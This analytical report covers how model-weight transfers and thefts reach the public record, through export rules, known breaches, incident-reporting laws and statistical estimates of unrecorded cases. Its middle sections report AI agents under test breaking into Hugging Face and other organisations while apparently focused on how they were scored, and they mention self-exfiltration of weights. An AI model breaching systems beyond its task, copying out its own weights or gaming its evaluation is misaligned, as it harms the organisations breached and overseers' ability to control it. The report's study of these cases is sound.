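Product pages can help to identify who runs the machines. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model as available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For fast mode, the page distinguishes between Anthropic-managed and Google-managed versions on Google's cloud, and it describes the version on Microsoft's service as hosted by Anthropic. Google therefore probably controls at least one copy, while Microsoft may only be selling access to a service that Anthropic runs. A compiler who counted all three cloud companies as new holders of the weights could be wrong about Microsoft.

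Cloud companies also publish lists of the regions in which customers can use each model. A region is a group of data centres in one area, such as Frankfurt. If a model is listed under Frankfurt, there may be a copy in Germany, but some services accept a request in one region and process it in another, so a customer in Frankfurt may be using weights in Virginia.

A contractual promise to process data only in Germany is much better evidence, because a model's weights must be in Germany to process requests there. But it does not show how many copies exist or when the first arrived. Region lists also change without notice, so an analyst who wants to date a transfer has to save them regularly. A company that uses a foreign data centre only for its own research would have no reason to include it in a region list.

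It is unclear whether a company must now tell any authority about such a move. Under 4E091, it would have needed a licence or an exception. Neither Morrison Foerster nor Holland & Knight describes a replacement duty to report the movement of weights. Older restrictions on embargoed countries and certain military users may still apply, but a developer can apparently copy a closed model to its own servers in London without telling BIS. Laws on reporting security incidents would not normally apply, because the copying is not a security incident.

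The November rule collects information about chips instead. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries. The exporter must also find out how the data centre checks its customers. If a foreign data centre does not supply enough information, BIS will presume the exporter knew of the prohibited use.

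The rule is aimed at large-scale computing. Its threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. One Nvidia H100 chip has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Kimi K3 can run on a single server with eight newer chips, which together total well under a tenth of the threshold. A data centre could therefore run a copied frontier model for a Chinese company without coming near the limit.

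Other parts of the chip rules relate more directly to weights. Morrison Foerster reports that American companies can receive chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand without the new licence, provided the exporter reports the shipment. BIS will learn from those reports where American companies are building capacity, but not which models they put there. In January 2026, the department also began to consider sales of more advanced chips to China case by case. According to the National Law Review, one condition is that cloud companies receiving the chips promise not to transfer weights trained on them. This restricts the movement of weights, but it depends on a private promise, and the public would probably learn of a breach only if the government prosecuted someone.

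### Licensing, free speech and published weights

The case for licensing weights is that nobody can recall a copy, so officials have to judge the recipient before the transfer. Licensing also gives them a dated record of lawful recipients, which would be useful if a model were later found with someone not on it.

Opponents can point to the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. A panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules in the meantime. In 2000 another appeals court held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code.

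It is not clear that these cases extend to weights. Programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another, but nobody can read billions of learned numbers that way. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a rule requiring permission to publish would directly affect that work. The objection is much weaker against a licence requirement for private sales, and weaker still against a duty to notify BIS when a company copies its own model abroad. 4E091 avoided most of the problem by excluding published weights.

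That exclusion leads to the practical objection that licensing one model achieves little if others can download a similar one. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* describes an approach in which officials ask whether a model materially adds to what an adversary can already do. The June order looks weak on that test. Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and Moonshot usually publishes its models' weights. In July, the government's own evaluators put Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 about six months behind the American frontier, according to the National Law Review.

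But those comparisons cover only what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do with its safeguards largely in place. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5, built on the same underlying model, is better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A foreign intelligence service that had Fable 5's weights could try to train the safeguards away, and might then have something close to Mythos 5. The argument from published models is therefore stronger against requiring a licence for access to Fable 5 than against requiring one for its weights.

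In June the Commerce Department claimed power over remote access to two models. In November BIS extended its controls on remote access to chips but removed the only classification for model weights. According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress that developers now know BIS can restrict a model's spread if they bypass the president's voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release. He expects more rules on frontier models. If those rules are also issued as private letters, officials may know a good deal about a few transfers they choose to examine, while the public will know only about those that a company or reporter discloses.

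## Stolen weights: few known cases and late disclosure

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their model weights, and for details of their security against such theft. Alper notes in the Reuters article *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies distilling their models, but that the public knows of few thefts of weights, and the article names none.

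The list of known thefts could be short because thieves seldom succeed, or because developers seldom notice a theft or disclose it. Outsiders cannot tell which, since a failed attempt normally leaves a trace only in the developer's own security logs.

Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately answered Reuters' questions. Khanna is the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, but his party was in the minority when he wrote, so he could not compel the companies to reply. The press page of the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) lists releases for 29 September and 2 October but none for the day of the letters, so Reuters is the main public source for them. The confidentiality rule for export licences does not cover any replies, so Khanna could publish them, and a company that knows this may answer only in general terms.

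### An earlier request from two senators

Five months before Khanna, Republican senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked nine companies about the same danger. They sent their letter on 29 April and requested written answers by 26 May. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) gives the text.

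The senators asked mostly about policies. They asked whether each company believes it can robustly secure its weights against Chinese attackers, and whether it would notify the US government if it "detects, suspects, or reasonably assesses" that a foreign-linked actor had accessed or copied them. A company without a notification policy had to say so and explain why. The senators also asked what a company would do if one of its models tried to send out its own weights.

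A company could answer all of this truthfully without revealing whether anyone had ever stolen one of its models. Khanna's request for known attempts is harder to answer that way. But even a complete reply would omit any thefts the company had not noticed.

Banks and Grassley also asked how many people have privileged access to the weights, how that number has changed, and how many of those people are Chinese nationals. The answers would help in judging the risk by showing how many insiders could take a copy, but they would not show whether any had done so.

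Khanna did not write to Microsoft or Amazon, which were on the senators' list. Both run other developers' models in their data centres, so a thief could take a copy of an OpenAI or Anthropic model from one of them. The developer might then learn of the theft only if the cloud company told it.

### Thefts of weights and thefts of other secrets

The clearest confirmed theft of weights was from NovelAI, a small company that sells story-writing and image-generation services. In October 2022 an intruder broke into its code repositories, and a torrent containing its private image models soon circulated on 4chan. NovelAI confirmed the breach within days. The public learned of the theft because someone posted the files. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks came to light in the same way, although people with lawful access to the weights probably started them. NovelAI's models were far less capable than today's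 frontier models, and no developer appears to have confirmed that a thief took a frontier language model and kept it for private use.

Recorded attempts are almost as rare. In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group, had emailed malicious software to OpenAI staff. OpenAI said the attempt failed. The group may have wanted weights, research plans or something else, so this was an attempted break-in but not clearly an attempt to steal weights.

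Criminal cases are better documented, but the best-known one concerns trade secrets other than model weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors charged that he had copied more than a thousand files about Google's AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers. Banks and Grassley cite the conviction as evidence of Chinese espionage, and also say that stealing weights is more like taking a finished product than a blueprint. By that comparison Ding took blueprints, because his files could help a company build machines for training a model, but the company could not run a Google model from them.

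Civil lawsuits need the same care. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential material about its Grok models before a planned move to OpenAI. Someone compiling a list of transfers might see "stole Grok secrets" in a headline and record a transfer of Grok's weights, but "confidential material" can mean source code, training methods or presentation slides. The entry would need a source stating that the material included weights, and in a civil case that statement would at first be only one party's allegation.

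Politicians add to the confusion by calling distillation "theft". In April 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, the bill would direct the government to identify entities in China and Russia that improperly distil American models and to consider sanctioning them. If Congress passed it, the government could publish a list of companies sanctioned under a "model theft" law without having found that any of them stole weights.

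In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) issued a joint report on Chinese models. One finding is that much of China's apparent progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models, but none of the five main findings concerns the theft of weights. The report has a classified annex, so Congress may know of cases it cannot describe publicly, but the annex may instead contain technical assessments or intelligence about companies.

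Even Reuters does not clearly distinguish weights from code, though a company could lose a great deal of code without losing its weights. Alper describes weights as the parameters "and the code" that make a model work, and the headline refers to Chinese access to sensitive code.

### How long disclosure took

In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The *New York Times* first reported the breach on 4 July 2024, citing two people familiar with it. According to the newspaper, executives had told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and had also informed the board. They decided not to announce the breach publicly because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with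 no ties to a foreign government.

The public therefore learned of the breach about fifteen months after the staff did. The *Times* reported that the intruder had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI could check this in those systems' access logs, but outsiders had to trust its conclusion. The company was probably less certain about who had broken in, because an intruder working for a government has good reason to pose as a private individual.

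Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems much more quickly, on 16 July 2026, five days after the attack began and three days after it ended. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own AI agents, which it was testing for hacking skills, had probably carried out the attack, so Hugging Face is very unlikely to have named the culprit in its first announcement. A detailed account came on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 agents had taken part.

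For weights, such an attack matters mainly if the intruder copied any of the private models that Hugging Face hosts for companies. The owner of a private model would depend on Hugging Face to find out. METR found that the agents seemed mainly focused on how the test scored them, so they were less likely to be trying to steal weights, but that finding alone does not establish which files they read.

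The Hugging Face record is unusually detailed because the intruders, OpenAI's AI agents, left records too. METR could study more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and OpenAI had a reason to help explain what its system had done. In an ordinary break-in, such as the one at OpenAI's forum in 2023, the intruders publish no account and the victim has only its own logs.

Other AI companies disclosed break-ins by their own models that summer. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April, and Meta reported a similar breach on 5 August. The Next Web points out that the companies disclosed every one of these incidents themselves and that no regulator caught any. All three companies had used the same testing contractor, Irregular, whose test environments were connected to the public internet. Hardly anyone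 outside the companies could have reported the breaches if the companies had kept quiet.

| Case | What the intruder obtained | Began | First public report | Theft of weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google chip files | Documents on chips and software | May 2022 | March 2024 | No |
| NovelAI | Image models and code | October 2022 | Within days | Yes |
| OpenAI's internal forum | Staff discussions | Early 2023 | July 2024 | Reportedly not |
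| Emails to OpenAI staff | Nothing, according to OpenAI | 2024 | October 2024 | No |
| Hugging Face | Access to internal systems | July 2026 | Five days later | Not established |

An average delay for stolen weights cannot be calculated from these cases, because only one was a theft of weights, and its files appeared online. The table also leaves out every case that is still secret, including those with the longest delays. The Google case may be the closest guide to a quiet theft by an insider. Prosecutors said that Ding began copying files in May 2022. Google, one of the world's most experienced companies in computer security, discovered the copying about nineteen months later, in December 2023, after learning that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a start-up. The indictment became public about three months after that, in March 2024.

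### Who might steal a model

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study from the American research organisation RAND, sorts possible attackers into five groups by the resources behind an operation. Amateurs have up to about 1,000 dollars and a few days. A skilled individual might have 10,000 dollars and several weeks. Criminal groups and insiders might have perhaps ten people, a million dollars and several months. An ordinary operation by a leading state agency might involve 100 people for a year and cost 10 million dollars. For a top-priority operation, such an agency could assign 1,000 people for years and spend up to a billion dollars.

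Attackers differ in skill and in what they would do with a stolen model. An amateur may post the files to impress others, and a criminal may demand a ransom, which reveals the theft to the victim. A state agency gains most if the developer never finds out, because a developer that knows can fix the weakness, warn its government and watch for signs that the copied model is in use. State agencies, the most capable attackers, therefore have the strongest reason to hide a theft and are also the best at hiding it.

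The cases on record come mostly from the other end of the range. NovelAI's thief revealed the theft by posting the files, and Ding was an insider whom Google identified by name. Outsiders would see the same record whether state agencies had never stolen a frontier model or had stolen several without being noticed.

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports on Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. The company warned investors that states or insiders could gain unauthorised access to proprietary data, including information about its models. It said people might take jobs there under false identities, and outsiders might pressure employees to hand over secrets.

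Anthropic described these as things that could happen, without saying whether any already had. But American securities law makes the wording slightly informative. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined the technology company Unisys four million dollars, partly for describing cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew of actual intrusions. Anthropic's lawyers would therefore have been wary of the word "could" if the company knew that someone had stolen its best model. The filing is weak evidence that Anthropic knew of no serious theft, but it is not evidence about whether the company had missed one.

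### From the theft to the public record

A theft of weights enters the public record only if someone notices it, works out what the thief took, and tells the people in charge, and they or the authorities then disclose it.

Since a theft leaves the original files in place, the developer has to notice the copying. Transferring a model of a terabyte or more causes an unusual amount of outgoing traffic, which developers can monitor or limit. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was doing this. The method protects only the copies on networks that the developer controls. If a spy copied Claude from a classified Pentagon network, the government or its contractor would have to notice.

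Staff who find signs of an intrusion have to work out what the intruder reached. If the logs are complete, they may be able to rule out that the weights were copied, but they may never know if someone deleted the logs or the company kept them for only thirty days. Either way, the company can truthfully announce that it has "no evidence" of theft. Readers can better distinguish the two cases if the company also states that investigators examined the relevant logs and that those logs covered the whole period of the intrusion.

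Inside the company, the employee who discovers the problem may also be the one who caused it, for example by leaving an account open. A manager may want to wait until the facts are clear, which can take months. Employees are also uncomfortable raising suspicions about a colleague, especially if the suspicion seems to depend on where the colleague's family lives. Confidential reporting lines help with some of these problems, but only when someone knows that something is wrong.

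Executives who learn of a theft have to decide whether to tell the authorities. The FBI can help find the thief, but it may also ask for documents and interview staff, and the company loses some control over what happens next. The executives may decide the matter is too small to report, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Their decision may have been reasonable given what they knew, but it left the government unable to check their belief that no foreign state was involved.

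Authorities may also have reasons to keep a theft secret. Prosecutors may keep an indictment sealed until they can arrest the suspect. If an intelligence agency learned of the theft by spying on the thief's government, announcing the theft could reveal how the agency found out. Officials may also not want a rival to learn how much they know about what it has. In such cases the developer might learn of the theft from its government and be unable to discuss it.

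A company has most to lose when it discloses a theft publicly. Customers might doubt its security, competitors could use the news against it, and investors might ask what the model is still worth. The timing is worse if the company is planning to sell shares. Some companies will still disclose early, because they expect the press to find out or because users need to protect themselves. Hugging Face has many thousands of users who might have had to change passwords or check their files after an attack, but a developer that loses its weights may have no customers who need to act.

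Journalists and employees can get around some of these obstacles. The *New York Times* learned of OpenAI's breach from people who knew about it, after the company told its whole staff. A theft known only to a few people on a security team is much less likely to reach a newspaper.

### What the law requires companies to report

California, New York and the European Union have each adopted rules on reporting serious AI incidents, and an older American securities rule can also apply. These rules treat stolen weights very differently.

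| Rule | When stolen weights count | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | If the access or copying "results in death or bodily injury" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
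| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Apparently the same condition as in California | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual report |
| EU code of practice | As a serious cybersecurity breach | First report within 5 days | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No regular publication |
| SEC rule of 2023 | If the incident is material to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it is material | SEC | The company's filing |

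California's law has been in force since January 2026 and covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes to them and exfiltration (removing a copy), but only if they result in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it for translation and code-breaking, the developer would not have to report the theft under this part of the law.

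The condition also delays the report in cases that do qualify. Suppose a thief takes a model in March, and in November somebody uses it in an attack that injures people. The developer would have to learn of the attack, recognise its own model and connect it with the theft before it could be said to have discovered a reportable incident. Failing to report can bring a fine of up to a million dollars, which is small compared with the value of a frontier model.

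The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. It covered "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of the weights. It required evidence that the incident had increased the risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. A theft by a hostile state might well have met that test even if nobody had been hurt. Later amendments brought most of the definitions into line with California's and appear to have added its condition about injury. New York kept its shorter deadline of 72 hours. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

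The European code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to what a register of stolen weights would need. Its category of serious cybersecurity breaches includes "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters, which covers both theft by an intruder and a model copying itself out. The provider has to send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning of its model's involvement, then updates, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

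The code is voluntary, however, and Meta, one of the five companies Khanna wrote to, refused to sign it in 2025. The EU's AI Act does bind Meta, and it requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. But the act defines a serious incident by its results, such as deaths, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. It is debatable whether providers must report a theft that has not yet had such a result.

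The SEC's rule is the only one of the four that puts individual incidents directly into a public database, though it does not mention AI. A listed company must describe the nature, scope and timing of a material cybersecurity incident, but may leave out technical details that would hinder its response. The US Attorney General can delay a filing to protect national security. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are listed, and Anthropic filed to join them in October. Each company decides whether an incident is material, and one as large as Alphabet could argue that the theft of a single model is not material if a successor is due in months. Anthropic would find that harder to argue, because its models are nearly all of its business.

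These rules would have added little in the earlier cases. None of the three AI rules would clearly have required OpenAI to report the 2023 breach, since the intruder reportedly took no weights and injured nobody. OpenAI was not a listed company, so the SEC's rule would not have applied either. NovelAI was far too small for any of the rules to apply. The rules would make the most difference when a large developer that has signed the European code notices a theft of its weights. Even then, the AI Office would know about the theft, but the public might not.

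### Whether any of this will produce public data

California exempts incident reports from its public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information from the reports. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It can pass individual reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. Officials may have to keep the summary vague because so few developers are covered, as with figures on export licences.

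Under the California law, a summary that lists no incidents involving weights would mean only that no developer had reported a theft that led to death or injury. It would not cover thefts without known victims, so it would not show that no AI models had been stolen in the state.

The rule could still change. On 18 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend further safety measures for the most powerful systems by 16 November. According to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), a Russian news article, OpenAI and Anthropic both told him in October that they support wider incident reporting. Its examples are models that get around safeguards or exceed their authority, neither of which describes a person stealing a copy of a model. Anthropic also proposed that developers publish risk reports at least every six months and that outside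 assessors get access to internal information. An assessor with access to security records could ask whether anyone had stolen weights, but would probably have to keep details of the developer's defences confidential.

Much of the other effort goes into sharing information privately. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to do this to detect distillation, and The Straits Times reports proposals in Congress for a centre, set up with the government's help, where companies could share more. The House Homeland Security Committee also recommends sharing threat information. A company that learns how an intruder got into a competitor can check its own systems, and companies will disclose more if the information is kept from the press. But such a centre could give its members a good list of attempted thefts while the public list stayed as short as it was when Khanna wrote his letters.

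## Estimating the missing transfers and forecasting from incomplete records

Public records miss different shares of transfers in different channels, so no single correction fits them all. The table rates how likely a transfer in each channel is to appear in a public record within about a year. The ratings are rough judgements from a handful of cases. Only the arms rating is supported by a measurement, which compared SIPRI's 1992 figures with government reports.

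| Channel | Detection probability | Delay | Detail recorded | Direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication: the release itself | High | Hours | Model, version, date, licence | Almost none |
| Publication: each later recipient | Low | Months, if ever | Download totals; a few holders that name the model in papers or tenders | Too few named holders; downloads can err either way |
| Leak posted in public | High | Days | The files, sometimes their origin | Misses copies that people pass on privately |
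| Licensed installation | Middling | Weeks for the contract, often never for the delivery | Customer and supplier, seldom version or location | Too high for open governments, too low for secretive ones |
| Classified installation, United States | Middling | Months to over a year | Supplier, often the network level, sometimes the model | Too low, least so for suppliers that go to court |
| Classified installation, elsewhere | Low | Unknown | Very little | Too low |
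| Company's own move abroad | Unknown | Unknown | Region lists, without dates or numbers of copies | Probably too low, though a listed region may hold no copy |
| Theft | Unknown, probably low for state agencies | Days to over a year in known break-ins | Whatever the victim or a prosecutor discloses | Too low, and tilted towards careless thieves |
| Major arms, for comparison | High for ships, about one in three for armour and artillery in 1992 | Up to a year or so | Type, number, supplier, recipient | Too low for small equipment |

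A low detection probability is less of a problem than an unknown one, because a compiler who knows that a record includes one transfer in ten can multiply by ten to get a rough total. For thefts and for companies' own transfers of weights abroad, nobody outside the companies and governments involved knows what fraction is recorded.

### What a count can and cannot show

Let λ (lambda) be the average number of transfers a year through one channel, and let p be the detection probability, the chance that a transfer enters the record. If transfers happen independently and p is the same for each, the record gains pλ entries a year on average. Twenty transfers a year with p = 0.1 produce an average of two entries, and so do four transfers a year with p = 0.5. More years of data improve the estimate of pλ but don't make it possible to estimate λ and p separately.

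Under this model, the number of entries in T years follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events, so the chance of an empty record is e^(−pλT). The record of frontier language models stolen for private use appears to be empty. Suppose it covers three years. The usual 95 per cent upper limit on pλ is the rate at which the record would be empty only 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−3pλ) to 0.05 gives pλ = ln(20)/3, or almost exactly one entry a year.

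That limit applies to recorded thefts. If p is 0.5, λ could be as high as 2 a year. If p is 0.1, λ could be as high as 10 a year, which would mean 30 thefts over the three years with no public report. The record is also consistent with no thefts at all.

The assumption of independence is doubtful for thefts. One flaw in a cloud company's systems might let an intruder take five developers' models, and one investigation might reveal all five thefts or none. If thefts came in batches of five, the limit would apply to batches, and the possible number of stolen models would be five times higher.

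Giving every theft the same p is worse, because thieves differ so much. If amateurs and state agencies each stole five models a year, and 80 per cent of the amateurs' thefts but only 2 per cent of the agencies' became public, the record would show about four amateur thefts a year and one state theft every ten years. An analyst might reasonably conclude that states had little interest in model weights.

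### When better reporting looks like more theft

Trends have the same ambiguity. If there are 20 transfers every year while p rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and then to 0.3, the record will show about 2, 4 and 6. A constant p of 0.1 with transfers rising from 20 to 40 and then 60 would give the same three numbers.

New York's reporting rules take effect in January 2027, and members of Congress have been asking developers about thefts. If the public learns of more thefts in 2027 than in 2026, better reporting could explain some or all of the increase.

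The dates of the thefts would help tell the explanations apart. A new reporting rule or a congressional inquiry tends to reveal old cases, so many of the new entries would describe thefts from before 2027. A real rise in theft would mostly add recent ones. Analysts could also count cases from a channel that the new rules don't affect, such as models posted on a public site, although a change in thieves' habits could also alter that count.

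Reporting delays can make transfers appear to fall when they haven't. Suppose 20 transfers happen each year and half eventually enter the record: two by the end of the year in which they happen, four more in the second year, two in the third and two in the fourth. A compiler working at the end of 2026 would find 10 transfers for 2023, 8 for 2024, 6 for 2025 and 2 for 2026. Transfers would seem to have dropped by four-fifths between 2023 and 2026, although the actual number stayed the same.

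A compiler who knows the usual delays can correct for this. In the example, 20 per cent of a year's eventual entries arrive by the end of that year, so a compiler with 2 entries for 2026 would estimate an eventual total of 10. Measuring the delays requires old editions of the record, which show how much each year's total grew later. SIPRI revises its arms data for every year back to 1950, so the delays could be measured for arms if somebody had kept the earlier figures.

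The correction is unreliable for the latest year, because one extra entry would raise the estimate from 10 to 15. It also accounts only for transfers that will eventually become public, so it misses the ten in each year that never will.

Delay also weakens the limit on thefts. If no theft ever became public within a year of happening, the latest of the three empty years would contain no information. The limit on pλ would rise from 1 to 1.5 a year, and with p = 0.1 there could be up to 15 thefts a year.

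Smuggling can take several months to become public even when many people know about it. In *Written Testimony*, Allen told the House science committee that he had heard from industry sources of large operations smuggling Nvidia chips into China by early 2024. Journalists interviewed members of eight smuggling networks in mid-2024. These schemes involved brokers, warehouses and customers, so a theft of model weights known to only three people could easily take longer to become public.

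### How much to learn from silence

A forecaster can still learn something from the absence of public reports. Suppose she believes there is a 20 per cent chance that a foreign government has stolen a particular model, and that such a theft would have had a 30 per cent chance of becoming public by now. No report has appeared.

Either the government stole the model and the theft stayed secret (probability 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14), or there was no theft (probability 0.80). Given the silence, the chance of a theft is therefore 0.14/(0.14 + 0.80), or about 15 per cent. If p were only 0.05, it would be 19 per cent, barely below her original estimate of 20 per cent.

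A lack of news about a public release is far more informative. Suppose she gave a 20 per cent chance that a developer had published a model's weights last week, and such a release had a 99 per cent chance of being in the news by now. The lack of news would cut her estimate to about 0.25 per cent.

Each further year of silence about the same suspected theft lowers the probability that it happened by less than a beginner might expect. Suppose a forecaster puts that probability at 20 per cent, and a real theft would have a 10 per cent chance of being exposed within one year and a 30 per cent chance within three. Her estimate falls to 18 per cent after one year of silence and to 15 per cent after three. The 30 per cent chance covers all three years together, so it would be wrong to apply it separately to each year.

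How much an absence of reports tells us therefore depends on whether anyone was in a position to notice a transfer. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) makes this argument about chips. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau has six control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, so a shortage of detailed cases does not prove that little smuggling takes place. Researchers traced chips in Russian weapons because Ukrainian soldiers collected the hardware. Nobody in China has a comparable opportunity and motive to collect smuggled chips, and stolen weights are even harder to find than chips.

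### Estimating a total from two lists

Capture-recapture can sometimes estimate p from the records themselves. Biologists developed it to count animals. To count fish, for example, they catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and see what share is marked. Two independent lists of transfers can replace the two catches.

One researcher might find 12 installations of AI models by searching contract databases, while another finds 10 by reading court papers and local newspapers, with six appearing on both lists. The second researcher found 6 of the first one's 12, so she seems to detect about half of all installations. If so, her 10 imply a total of about 20. In general, the estimate is the product of the two lists' lengths divided by the number of installations on both, here 12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

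Together the lists contain 16 different installations, so the estimate of 20 implies that there are four neither researcher found. The estimate is imprecise because the numbers are so small. A common correction for small samples gives 19 instead of 20, and an approximate 95 per cent range runs from the 16 already known to about 25.

The estimate comes out too low if one researcher copies from the other. Suppose the second reads the first one's list and adds four installations that she had missed. She now has 14, of which 10 are on both lists, and the formula gives 12 × 14/10, or about 17. Neither researcher has discovered anything new, but they now appear to have found nearly everything. Two trackers that rely on the same Reuters article have this problem even if their compilers had no contact with each other.

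Lists that specialise in different kinds of transfer cause the opposite error. If one covers American contracts and the other mostly Chinese tenders, they may share only two entries, and the estimate rises to 60. False entries also raise the estimate, because a rumour on one list is unlikely to match anything on the other.

The method estimates only the number of transfers that each list had some chance of including, and some transfers have no chance of appearing on either. If another 30 installations are so secret that no contract database, court paper or newspaper could mention them, the two lists will not change and the estimate will still be 20, although the true total is 50.

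The researchers also have to recognise when two entries describe the same transfer. This is easy for o3 at Los Alamos, where both the model and the machine are named, but much harder when two reports mention only "frontier AI" on a classified network. Counting one installation as two would reduce the overlap and inflate the estimated total.

Capture-recapture might therefore work for open records of one kind of transfer, such as Chinese military tenders that name a model and appear on several websites. It can't estimate the number of secret thefts of frontier models, because the formula divides by the number of cases that two lists share, which is zero when both lists are empty.

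### An estimate of smuggled chips

Analysts have made several estimates of how many advanced AI chips smugglers bring into China. These are among the closest available comparisons for stolen weights, because smugglers and weight thieves both hide what they do, and outsiders know of only scattered cases.

Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to get a range of results.

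In Grunewald and Fist's main scenario, shell companies buy chips abroad, and vendors in China resell them. The *Wall Street Journal* had found about 70 sellers advertising such chips and had verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist assumed the true number could be roughly half or double the 70, or 38 to 150 vendors, and that each vendor sold an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month.

The estimate depends heavily on these two ranges. As a rough check, multiplying their geometric midpoints, about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips per vendor a year, gives 118,000 chips, which is near the published median. Multiplying the two lowest values gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two highest gives 1.8 million.

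Grunewald and Fist's other scenario adds between one and ten real cloud companies that act as fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 per cent of them. They gave a 75 per cent chance that only the vendors mattered, a 20 per cent chance that both routes did, and a 5 per cent chance that their whole framework was wrong.

As a check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 Nvidia H100s, though some listings were probably fake.

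Such estimates can change greatly when new cases emerge. In October 2023, the same two researchers estimated a 50 per cent chance that a concerted smuggling effort would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median estimate for 2024 was eleven times as high.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period. The research group estimates that chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases add up to about 282,000. Two cases, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for 252,000 of these. If reporters and prosecutors had missed those two, the public total would have been about 30,000.

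Unlike CNAS, Epoch AI gives an explicit detection probability. Its median is 25 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. It drew on detection rates of 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. Dividing 282,000 by 0.25 would give 1.1 million, but Epoch AI also discounts for allegations that may be false and for chips that may never have arrived in China, and its estimate from these cases is 530,000.

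Epoch AI made a second estimate, 700,000, from the number of vendors in the resale market and their sales. The combined figure of 660,000 averages the simulated results from both methods, with more weight on the first. The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging because they start from largely different evidence. The first uses indictments and press investigations of diverted chips, and the second uses reporting on dealers in China.

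The agreement between research groups would be stronger evidence if their estimates were independent. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, well within Epoch AI's range. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI's resale model also follows CNAS in its assumptions about vendors, so an error in those assumptions would affect all three estimates.

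Epoch AI also ran into the matching problem that affects capture-recapture. The *Financial Times* reported that over a billion dollars' worth of chips reached China in mid-2025, and prosecutors described Supermicro servers going there in the same period. Outsiders could not tell how many chips appeared in both accounts.

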